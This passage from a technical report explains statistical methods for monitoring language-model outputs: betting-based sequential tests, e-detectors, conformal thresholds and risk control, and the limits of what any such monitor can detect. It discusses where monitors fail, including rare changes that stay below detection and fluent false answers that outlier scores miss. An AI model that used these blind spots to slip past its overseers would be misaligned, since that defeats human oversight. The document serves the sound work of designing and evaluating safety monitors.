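Allowing checks at any time reduces a test's power. Suppose the bank instead decides beforehand to label 260 answers and raise an alarm if six or more are harmful. This test has a 4.8% probability of a false alarm and 79% power against a harmful rate of 3%. At the same rate, the e-process has a 64% probability of raising an alarm by answer 260, and it needs about 380 answers to reach 79%.

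Part of the loss arises because the e-process's actual false alarm probability is below the allowed limit. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) account for this gap exactly. Wealth overshoots the threshold, it shrinks on average when the game is unfavourable, and some of it remains when monitoring ends without an alarm. In the bank's case, at a rate of exactly 1% and with no end to monitoring, only the overshoot contributes. Wealth averages about 29 instead of 20 when a false alarm occurs, so the lifetime false alarm probability is about 1/29, or 3.5%.

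An operator who commits to a last look can recover some of the power. De la Peña and colleagues tested a 50% rate against 60%, with a last look at observation 150. The threshold of 20 gave a false alarm probability of 2.95% and a power of 64%. Lowering it to 13.15 raised these to 4.99% and 71%. The lower threshold has no false alarm guarantee after observation 150, so it suits a planned audit better than an open-ended monitor.

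The other drawback is that the gambler has to choose a bet. Ramdas and colleagues explain that, among all bets against a single null distribution, the likelihood ratio for the true alternative makes wealth grow fastest. But the bank does not know the true rate. If it is 2%, the bet on 3% needs about 1,500 answers, twice as many as a bet on 2% would. If it is 1.5%, the assistant is breaking the policy, but the monitor will probably never report it. A few very lucky runs still push up the average wealth from the bet on 3%, but the logarithm of wealth falls by 0.0036 per answer on average, so in the long run wealth almost certainly shrinks towards zero. The logarithm breaks even at a rate of 1.8%, or one harmful answer in 55, which matches the deadlines above.

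A bad bet can't raise the false alarm rate above the guaranteed limit, but it can make the monitor useless. The usual remedy is to divide the initial unit among several bets and add up the results. With a third each on 2%, 3% and 5%, the total is always at least a third of what the best of the three would have made alone. At a true rate of 3%, by the same logarithmic calculation, the monitor needs at most about 83 more answers to raise an alarm. That delay seems worth accepting for protection against a wrong guess, and I expect most operators would accept it.

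The method also works for scores that are not simply yes or no. Ramdas and Wang give a bet for any score $Z$ between 0 and 1 whose average should be at most $\mu$, such as a judge's rating of harm. Wealth is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda (Z - \mu), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1/\mu.$$

The average factor is at most 1 whatever the distribution of the score, so the bank doesn't need to model how its judge's ratings vary. For harmful and harmless labels with $\mu = 0.01$, the bank's likelihood ratio is the same as the bet with $\lambda = 2.02$. The maximum $\lambda$ is 100, and a gambler who chose it would lose everything at the first harmless answer.

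### Confidence sequences

The bank may want an estimate of the harmful rate as well as an alarm. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has the same weakness as an ordinary test. It contains the true value with a probability of 95% at one planned sample size, but if the bank recalculates it every day, it will sooner or later miss. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that are all correct together with a stated probability:

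$$P(\theta \in C_t \text{ for every } t \ge 1) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The bank can construct such an interval by running a separate e-process against each possible value of the rate and keeping the values whose e-processes have not reached $1/\alpha$. In the run above, 1% drops out of the interval at answer 71. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones at the same sample size, for the same reason the e-process has less power.

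GLIDE uses this construction for batches of labelled data. It estimates the average error rate over all batches so far and raises an alarm when the lower end of the interval exceeds a limit chosen by the user. According to its documentation, a long stable history delays the alarm. If the bank had a harmful rate of 0.5% for 40 weeks and then 3%, with batches of equal size, the running average would take another ten weeks to reach 1%. It would take one week if the rate had risen after only four weeks at 0.5%. GLIDE's suggested remedy is to average over recent batches only.

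### E-detectors

The gambler's wealth has a more severe form of the same problem. At a harmful rate of exactly 1%, its logarithm falls by an average of 0.0092 per answer. After 1,000 answers at that rate, the wealth is typically about 0.0001. If the rate then rises to 3%, the gambler needs about 700 answers to get back to one unit. After a year at 1% with 400 audited answers a day, recovery at 3% would take more than eight months.

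The likelihood ratio works well for testing whether the rate has been too high since the start, but it detects later changes poorly. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by having a new gambler start betting at every answer, each with one unit. If the rate rises at answer 5,000, the gambler who starts there has no earlier losses to recover.

The bank doesn't have to keep thousands of accounts. If $L_n$ is the factor for the latest answer, here 3 or 0.98, the combined wealth of all gamblers is

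$$M_n = L_n (M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The bank can also track only the richest gambler's wealth, $M_n = L_n \max(M_{n-1}, 1)$. The logarithm of $M_n$ is essentially the CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios that Lorden studied. E-detectors extend that chart to problems where the operator can't write down a likelihood but can construct an e-process.

With a new unit entering at every step, the total no longer has an average of at most 1, and Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. The definition of an e-detector is instead that, as long as nothing has changed, its average at any stopping time $\tau$ is at most the average of $\tau$ itself. In gambling terms, the players can't expect to hold more than they have paid in. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $c$, then

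$$E[\tau] \ge E[M_\tau] \ge c.$$

The average run length is therefore at least $c$. The bank sets $c$ at 146,000 so that, at 400 answers a day, false alarms are at least a year apart on average. A new bet on 3% grows to that size in about 900 answers, or 2.3 days. Shin and colleagues recommend using the combined total rather than the richest gambler's total when both have this threshold, because the combined total is always at least as large and so reaches the threshold no later.

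Their example uses the winning and losing margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. It assumes only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the average margin before any change was at most −1. With a guaranteed average of 1,000 games between false alarms, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned. The example shows how few assumptions the method needs, but it is weaker evidence of the method's speed because it is a single series with a well-known change.

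### A lifetime guarantee or an average run length

With an average run length of a year, false alarms will occur about once a year or less often. Ville's inequality gives a much stronger guarantee, a 95% chance of never having one. Shin and colleagues describe how to keep that guarantee while still restarting the bets, by giving later gamblers smaller stakes so that all the stakes add up to at most one unit. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

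The table compares the three designs when the rate rises from 1% to 3%. The delays come from the logarithmic calculation, which ignores overshoot. For the restarted designs, the delays are based only on the bet that begins when the rate rises. In the design with shrinking stakes, the gambler who starts at answer $j$ stakes $1/(j(j+1))$.

| Design | Guarantee if the rate stays at or below 1% | Delay if the rate is 3% from launch | Delay if it rises after a stable year |
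|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from launch | at most 5% chance of ever having a false alarm | 0.6 days | about 256 days |
| Restarted bets, shrinking stakes | at most 5% chance of ever having a false alarm | 0.7 days | 5 days |
| Restarted bets, equal stakes (e-detector) | at least a year between false alarms on average | 2.3 days | 2.3 days |

A single bet suits a question about one fixed object, such as whether a new release meets the 1% limit. An auditor who would publicly accuse a vendor, or a regulator who would take a product off the market, also has good reason to insist on a lifetime guarantee, because one false alarm could do lasting damage. An e-detector is usually the better choice for a service that runs indefinitely, where an alarm takes up an engineer's morning. It is slightly slower at launch, but its performance doesn't decline as the service keeps running.

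*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses such bets to compare two versions of a language model, and the e-valuator method applies them to the steps of an agent run.

### Which kinds of dependence are allowed

Ville's inequality holds even if the answers are not independent, as long as each bet is fair or unfavourable given everything that happened before it. For the bank, this means that the probability of a harmful answer must be at most 1% at every step, whatever the earlier answers were.

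The rate may drift from day to day as long as it stays below the limit. Earlier results may influence which questions come next, and Choi proves that his version of the test remains valid even if someone selects the inputs in response to past outcomes. The gambler may also change the bet after every answer, but must do so before the next label arrives.

The false alarm guarantee can fail when harmful answers cluster, even if the long-run rate is within the limit. Suppose each conversation contains two answers, both harmful in 1% of conversations and both harmless in the rest. The overall rate is exactly 1%, but after a harmful first answer the second is certain to be harmful too. A conversation with harmful answers multiplies the gambler's wealth by 9 and a harmless one multiplies it by 0.96, for an average of 1.04. The gambler's expected wealth therefore grows, and the lifetime false alarm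 probability rises from 3.5% to about 16%, three times the promised maximum. The bank can avoid this by treating each conversation as one observation and setting a limit on the share of conversations that contain a harmful answer.

A rate that varies slowly around the limit causes the same problem. If the rate is 0.5% on weekdays and 2.25% at weekends, it averages 1% over the week, but the weekend bets favour the gambler. The test as described enforces the limit at every moment, so the bank would have to decide whether its policy does the same or limits only the weekly average.

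The 1% limit also has an advantage over control charts because it is a policy, which the bank doesn't need to estimate. If the null hypothesis is instead that the assistant behaves as it did in the baseline, the operator has to estimate that behaviour from data, and the guarantee becomes approximate. For example, *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses bets that learn from a live stream of text, and it proves control of the average run length only in the limit of a large calibration set.

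## Mathematical results: outlier scores and calibrated thresholds for a single output

Control charts and betting tests need many outputs before they raise an alarm, so they would not have stopped the shop's agent from sending one customer another customer's address. To block an answer before it goes out, the operator needs a score for that answer alone and a threshold for the score.

### Distance from earlier answers

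Many outlier scores for text start from an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Texts with similar content get similar embeddings. Operators usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine distance is one minus that cosine, so it is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles.

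A simple score is the distance $d(x)$ from an answer $x$ to the closest of a set of reference answers. A z-score puts that distance on a common scale:

$$z(x) = \frac{d(x) - m}{s}.$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same distance for other acceptable answers. If $m$ is 0.20 and $s$ is 0.05, an answer at a distance of 0.35 has a z-score of 3.

The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for the direction in which an embedding differs from the baseline. With $x$ now standing for the embedding itself, it is

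$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average baseline embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose there were only two coordinates, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. An answer 3 units from the average along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1. An answer 3 units away along the second has a distance of 3, because baseline answers rarely differ that much in that direction.

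*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of distance by their AUC on 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A score no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5. Straight-line distance from the average had an AUC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.944.

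They also found that the safe texts lay in a thin shell around their average, as expected with many coordinates. If 1,024 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the distance from the average is nearly always between 30 and 34. A text right at the average would therefore be extremely unusual, but it would count as the most ordinary text by both distances.

The covariance matrix of 1,024 coordinates has 524,800 distinct entries, so the operator needs a large baseline to estimate it. If the baseline has fewer texts than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be used. A common shortcut is to ignore the correlations and keep only the variance of each coordinate.

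A single average is also a poor summary of answers that form groups. If the shop's agent writes mostly about refunds and delivery times, the average embedding lies between the two groups, where there may be no answers at all. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026), which deals with faults in software code, uses the average cosine distance to the $k$ closest baseline examples:

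$$s_k(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i \in N_k(x)} \cos(x, x_i).$$

With $k = 1$, one odd answer in the baseline is enough to make similar answers look normal. With $k = 50$, a legitimate group of only 20 answers looks unusual, because most of the 50 neighbours lie outside the group.

### Token probabilities

Other scores come from the probabilities that the language model assigns while writing. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, the entropy at that position is

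$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \ln p_t(v),$$

with the sum over every candidate token. Entropy is zero when one candidate has all the probability, and it is $\ln 50 = 3.9$ when 50 candidates are equally likely. The token log-probability, $\ln p_t(w_t)$, depends only on the token $w_t$ that the model actually picked. It is near zero for an expected token and strongly negative for a surprising one.

To score a whole answer, the operator can average these numbers or take the most extreme one. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) used the lowest log-probability in each step of a mathematical solution. This was a weaker signal than a dedicated verifier in their experiments.

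A model may spread its probability over many tokens for harmless reasons. If "Hello", "Hi", "Thanks" and "Sorry" are equally likely openings for a reply, the entropy is 1.39 nats and all four are fine. The same model might wrongly give last year's returns deadline with a probability of 0.99.

### Unusual outputs and harmful outputs

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili to measure how often monitors flag unfamiliar but acceptable text. They point out that developers can add such conversations to the training data so that similar ones no longer count as unusual. This may also make harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual.

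The opposite error, accepting a false answer, is harder to fix. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) scored answers by how far they departed from the documents they were supposed to summarise or quote. False answers made by swapping in answers to other questions averaged 0.493, compared with 0.110 for faithful answers. But false answers written by ChatGPT averaged 0.332, compared with 0.302 for faithful ones, so the score hardly separated them. A sentence with the wrong date is still close in wording and subject to the document that has the right date.

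*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such failures follow from what the scores measure. Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so it represented dogs much like cats, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of only 0.537. In larger image models, they improved the AUC by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But the useful directions differed between kinds of outlier, and an operator can't choose them without examples of what the monitor should catch.

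Ganguly and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that attacks on language models must depart from normal language to work, so a monitor that learns only what acceptable text looks like can catch new attacks. This is plausible for garbled strings and elaborate role-play, but not for a fluent answer that gives a wrong deadline. Their benchmarks also drew harmful texts from one collection and safe texts from another, so a detector could score well by telling the collections apart. In the multilingual tests, it might have scored well just by detecting that a prompt was not in English.

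*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors that use no examples of harm with a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples, using the internal activations of six language models. On LLaMA3-8B, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUC of 0.913. The paper's own method, which groups the safe examples and measures distance from the nearest group using only the features most often active, reached 0.937, and the classifier reached 0.972. On the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, the classifier reached 0.982, while no version of the paper's method exceeded 0.794. For a new kind of harm, however, an operator won't have the unsafe examples needed to train such a classifier.

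### A guardrail that fails in both directions

Machine Learning Mastery's 2026 tutorial *Implementing Statistical Guardrails for Non-Deterministic Agents* combines a distance score and an entropy score in a few lines of Python, but neither score works.

The first check compares an answer with two reference sentences, "The system is operational." and "Access is granted to authorized users." It computes the cosine distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ to them and then

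$$z = \frac{\min(d_1, d_2) - \text{mean}(d_1, d_2)}{\text{sd}(d_1, d_2)}.$$

The code rejects the answer if $z$ exceeds 2. But the smallest distance can't exceed the mean distance, so $z$ is never positive and the code never rejects an answer, however many references there are. With two references, the minimum lies $|d_1 - d_2|/2$ below the mean and the standard deviation is also $|d_1 - d_2|/2$, so $z$ is always −1, or 0 if the distances are equal.

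The tutorial tests the answer "The moon is made of blue cheese" and shows a printed rejection with a z-score of 3.847. Its code cannot produce this result, and would instead give −1 and accept the answer.

The formula for $z(x)$ above correctly compares the answer's smallest distance with the distances of acceptable answers, rather than with the answer's own other distances. Two acceptable answers are far too few to estimate $m$ and $s$.

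The second check takes the probability $p_t$ of each token the model picked and computes $-\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$. This has the same form as entropy, but it sums over the picked tokens across the answer instead of all the candidates at one position. Every token adds something, so the sum grows with the length of the answer. The code rejects any answer whose sum exceeds 3.5.

| Answer | Tutorial's sum | Tutorial's decision | Average of $-\ln p_t$ |
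|---|---|---|---|
| 36 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 3.41 | pass | 0.11 |
| 37 tokens, each with probability 0.9 | 3.51 | reject | 0.11 |
| 76 tokens, each with probability 0.01 | just under 3.5 | pass | 4.61 |

A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.095 to the sum and one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.046, so a confident two-sentence answer fails while a longer answer made entirely of improbable tokens passes.

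An operator who has only the probabilities of the chosen tokens can use the average in the last column, which doesn't grow with length and is higher for less probable tokens. An operator who has the probabilities of all candidates can average $H_t$ over the positions. Both scores need a new threshold, because their definitions don't imply one. A z-score limit of 2 would flag about 2.3% of acceptable answers if their distances were normally distributed, but they may not be.

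### A threshold from ranks

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, provides a valid threshold for any score without assumptions about its distribution. The operator collects a calibration set of $n$ acceptable outputs and computes their scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, where higher means more unusual. None of these outputs may also serve as a reference, since an answer is at distance zero from itself. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn the score $s$ of a new output into a p-value. With high scores as the unusual ones, it is

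$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n + 1}.$$

The null hypothesis is that the new output is exchangeable with the calibration outputs, meaning that the joint distribution of all $n+1$ of them does not depend on their order. The proof that $p$ is valid takes three steps:

1. Rank all $n+1$ scores from highest to lowest, assuming no ties. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$.
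2. The p-value is the new score's rank divided by $n+1$.
3. The probability that $p \le \alpha$ is therefore the number of ranks up to $\alpha(n+1)$, divided by $n+1$, which is at most $\alpha$.

Ties can only make the p-value larger, so the false alarm rate stays within the limit.

With 999 acceptable calibration outputs and a target of 1%, the shop flags a new answer if no more than nine calibration scores equal or exceed its score. Ten of the 1,000 possible ranks lead to a flag, so the false alarm rate is exactly 1% per output, or an average of 50 false alarms on 5,000 acceptable answers a day. To average one a day, the shop needs a target of 0.02%, which requires at least 4,999 calibration outputs because $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$.

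A valid threshold doesn't make a score better at separating false answers from faithful ones. Sinha calibrated on false answers instead of acceptable ones, which limits missed detections rather than false alarms, and aimed to catch 95% of them. On the ChatGPT data, the monitor caught 94.5% of the false answers, close to the target, but it also flagged every faithful answer, so the false answers it missed had scored as more faithful than any of the faithful ones.

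### Conformal risk control

Some errors are a matter of degree. A checker that marks false sentences in a long answer may find three out of four. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper limit $B$ and never rises as a setting $\lambda$ becomes more cautious. For the checker, the loss could be the share of false sentences that it leaves unmarked. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration example $i$, the operator chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies

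$$\hat\lambda = \inf\left\{\lambda : \frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha\right\}.$$

The expected loss on the next output is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the most cautious setting always keeps the loss within $\alpha$.

The proof again relies on exchangeability. Suppose the operator also knew the loss on the new output and chose the setting at which the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$. The new output is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss would be at most $\alpha$. The operator doesn't know that loss, so they use the maximum, $B$, instead. This can only make the chosen setting more cautious, and a more cautious setting never increases the loss.

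For false alarms, $\lambda$ is the alarm threshold and the loss is 1 if the monitor flags an acceptable output and 0 otherwise. With $n = 999$, $B = 1$ and a target of 1%, the condition is

$$\frac{\text{number flagged} + 1}{1000} \le 0.01.$$

At most nine calibration outputs may be flagged, the same answer as the p-value gave.

Schirmer and colleagues apply this to monitors that check an answer repeatedly while the model writes it. Their loss is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm at any step of an acceptable answer. The threshold therefore depends on the worst score in each calibration answer, and repeated checks within an answer do not inflate the false alarm rate.

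The guarantee can fail if a stricter threshold sometimes increases the loss. One such loss is the error rate among answers that pass a filter. If one correct and one wrong answer pass, the rate is 50%, and a stricter threshold that blocks only the correct one raises it to 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some such losses the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the proof of the guarantee into two parts. A loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter makes the algorithm stable, and stability is enough for risk control. The guarantee can therefore cover other losses if the operator can establish stability in another way.

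### The average calibration set and the one in hand

The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn, but the shop has one calibration set and uses it for months. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expectation in conformal risk control is likewise taken over both the calibration data and the new output.

Bates and colleagues show how the false alarm rate varies between calibration sets. If the score is continuous and the outputs are independent, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. For the shop, the parameters are 10 and 990. The average rate is 1%, but about 46% of calibration sets give a higher rate. Nine sets in ten give a rate between about 0.5% and 1.6%, or 27 to 78 false alarms a day.

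The alternative is a guarantee that holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that its rate is at most 1%. A threshold with a true rate of exactly 1% would flag four or fewer of the 999 calibration outputs about 3% of the time, and five or fewer nearly 7% of the time. Only the first probability is below 5%, so the shop may allow at most four flags instead of nine.

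| Target of 1% false alarms | On average over calibration sets | With 95% confidence for this set |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest usable calibration set | 99 | 299 |
| Flags allowed among 999 outputs | 9 | 4 |
| Flags allowed among 9,999 outputs | 99 | 83 |

The higher threshold reduces power, though the difference shrinks as the calibration set grows. A company that will rely on one threshold for a long time should generally still use the higher one, because the average guarantee is an average over many calibration sets and the company will use only one. The average guarantee makes more sense for an operator who recalibrates often on fresh data or runs many separately calibrated monitors.

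Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, they are valid at every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration outputs and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different outputs dependent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all of the day's p-values will be too small. An operator might combine the p-values with Fisher's test to check whether the whole stream has changed, but that test assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues' formula gives a false alarm rate of about 25% for Fisher's test at a nominal 5% level, with 5,000 daily answers and 999 calibration outputs. They also provide a corrected version of the test.

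### Error rates among flagged and released answers

The probability that a flagged output is bad depends on how common bad outputs are, so neither guarantee gives it. Suppose that five of the shop's 5,000 answers are bad on a typical day and the monitor catches four. It also flags about 50 acceptable answers, so 7% of the flagged answers are bad. If 100 answers were bad and the monitor caught 80, 62% of the flagged answers would be bad. The threshold and the false alarm rate are the same in both cases, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that an answer has a 99% chance of being bad.

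For a batch of outputs, an operator can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ordinary outputs among those flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the outputs with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure limits this rate for conformal p-values even though they share a calibration set, but again only on average over calibration sets.

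The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a lot of calibration data. With 999 calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For 5,000 answers and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, that p-value alone is not enough to flag anything unless at least 50 answers score above every calibration output. An output counts as "ordinary" if it comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, so if that set has no Icelandic, flagging a correct answer in Icelandic counts as a true discovery.

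*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal risk control to a score based on embeddings. Its loss counts answers the system both acts on and gets wrong, so the method limits these errors as a share of all answers. The shop may care more about the error rate among the answers it sends, which can be much higher. If the limit is 2% of all answers and the shop sends only a tenth of them, up to a fifth of those it sends may be wrong.

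Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, bounds the error rate among the released answers directly. Because that rate can rise with caution, Kotte tests thresholds from the strictest downwards with a high-probability bound and stops at the first failure. Some targets force the system to withhold many answers however good the score is. If a share $\mu$ of all answers is wrong and the system withholds a share $a$, at least $\mu - a$ of all answers are still both released and wrong. To keep the error rate among released answers at or below $\alpha$, the system needs $\mu - a \le \alpha(1-a)$, or

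$$a \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

In one of Kotte's tests, a language model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% when extracting names from news text. Reducing the average error of the released outputs to 10% would require withholding at least 15.6% of all outputs, even with a score that ranked them perfectly by error.

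## Mathematical results: what no monitor of this kind can guarantee

Kotte's bound on withheld answers holds no matter how good the score is. Several other limits are just as general and apply to control charts, betting tests and calibrated thresholds.

### Harm too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose the bank's reviewers read $n$ randomly chosen answers and find nothing harmful. If harmful answers occur independently at a rate $p$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

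$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 harmless answers, the bank can therefore claim a rate below 0.3%. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 299,572 harmless answers in a row, which takes about two years at 400 audits a day. If the reviewers find one harmful answer, the requirement rises to about 474,000.

Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits the classic discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that observing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Engineers use the same reasoning when they require a system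 to complete a set number of runs without a failure, a method that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes.

Such tests also reject many good systems. For a limit of 1%, the rule requires 299 clean trials. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a system would need a true rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

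A better formula can't lower the bound at 95% confidence. Suppose a method reported a bound of $2/n$ after $n$ harmless answers. A system whose rate of harmful answers is just above $2/n$ would still give $n$ harmless answers about 13% of the time, and the method's bound would be wrong each time. The method would therefore have only about 87% confidence.

The best reply is to ask instead how likely the next output is to contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, as Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) do in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. They observe that developers can often fix a failure, or plan for it, once they know about it. The probability of an unseen kind of failure can only fall as testing reveals more kinds.

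In the method, gamblers bet that the probability of a new kind of failure is below some value $u$. Each output multiplies a gambler's wealth by $1 + \lambda u$ if it shows no new kind of failure, and by $1 - \lambda(1-u)$ if it shows one. The bet is fair or unfavourable while the true probability is $u$ or more. Because the probability starts high and falls later, new gamblers keep joining with smaller stakes, as in the restarted bets with a lifetime guarantee. The developer can check the bound on the probability after every test and stop when it is low enough.

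Suppose the bank's testers find 30 harmful answers in 3,000, all belonging to three kinds that had appeared by test 500. The harmful rate is 1%, but the bound on the rate of new kinds can be well below that. If the testers find no failures in $n$ tests, any failure would be of a new kind, so the bound is no lower than $3/n$.

Li and colleagues obtained tighter bounds on records of real coding-agent sessions than with the Good–Turing estimator, the standard method for estimating the probability that the next animal observed belongs to an unseen species. The basic method assumes that testers draw inputs independently from the same distribution as in deployment, though an extension allows the two distributions to differ. Someone must also decide which failures count as the same kind. A repair that introduces new failures would make the earlier tests a poor guide to the repaired system.

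### Changes that affect few outputs

Detecting a change has a similar limit. Suppose an update alters one answer in 10,000, and an operator tests for a change on 1,000 answers with a false alarm rate of 5%. No test can then have power above about 15%.

The proof uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

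$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

1. Let $P$ be the distribution of one answer before the update and $Q$ the distribution after it. An update that alters a share $\varepsilon$ of answers can't change the probability of any event by more than $\varepsilon$, so $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \varepsilon$.
2. Imagine that the old and new versions answer the same $n$ questions with the same random draws, so that their answers differ only where the update alters one. The probability of a difference anywhere in the two samples is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $n\varepsilon$. The distance between the distributions of the whole samples can't exceed this.
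3. A test raises an alarm for some samples and not for others. The samples that raise an alarm form an event, whose probability before the update is at most $\alpha$. After the update, its probability can be higher by at most the total variation distance.

The result is

$$\text{power} \le \alpha + 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \le \alpha + n\varepsilon.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $n = 1000$, the first bound is 14.5% and the second is 15%. Both apply to any rule that uses only these 1,000 answers, including a neural network that takes their full text as input. The second bound also holds when the answers are not independent, as long as the chance of a first difference is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step.

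An ideal test could also come close to this bound. An operator who recognised every altered answer, and otherwise raised an alarm at random 5% of the time, would have a power of 14.0%.

More data helps, but how much depends on the score. Even with a score that identifies altered answers perfectly, a power of 80% requires at least 13,900 answers, or about three days of the shop's traffic. If the altered answers are extra refusals and the shop only counts refusals, it has to distinguish a refusal rate of 2.01% from 2%, which takes about 12 million answers, or more than six years of traffic.

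Operators can often detect a change with fewer questions by choosing which ones to ask. Suppose one question in 5,000 is about returning batteries, and the update alters half of those answers. Only 1 in 10,000 answers in ordinary traffic is altered, but ten test questions about returning batteries would produce at least one altered answer 99.9% of the time. The bound still holds, with $\varepsilon$ now equal to one half. However, the shop must think of testing battery returns beforehand.

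### Alarms that are mostly false

Rates of 1 in 10,000 occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives an initial estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania, and describes such conversations as hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

When one answer in 1,000 was bad, 7% of the alarms from the shop's monitor were correct. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 90% of harmful answers and has the same 1% false alarm rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones per million answers. Only 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

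The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows what determines this share. If $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are harmful, $s$ the share of harmful outputs the detector catches, and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$\frac{\text{true alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{s}{f}.$$

Here the first factor is 1/9,999 and the second is 90. Catching every harmful answer would raise the second factor only to 100. For half the alarms to be true, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 11,000 harmless answers, a rate of about 0.009%.

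*HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates language models as citation checkers, also concludes that the ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate is decisive. If 2% of references are faulty, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, which implies a ratio of about two. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty references, but fewer than 3% of their flags would be correct at the same 2%, so they must have flagged more than half of the sound references. Detection and false alarm rates don't depend on the share of references that are faulty, so a benchmark can still show which checker is better even if that share is far higher than in real papers.

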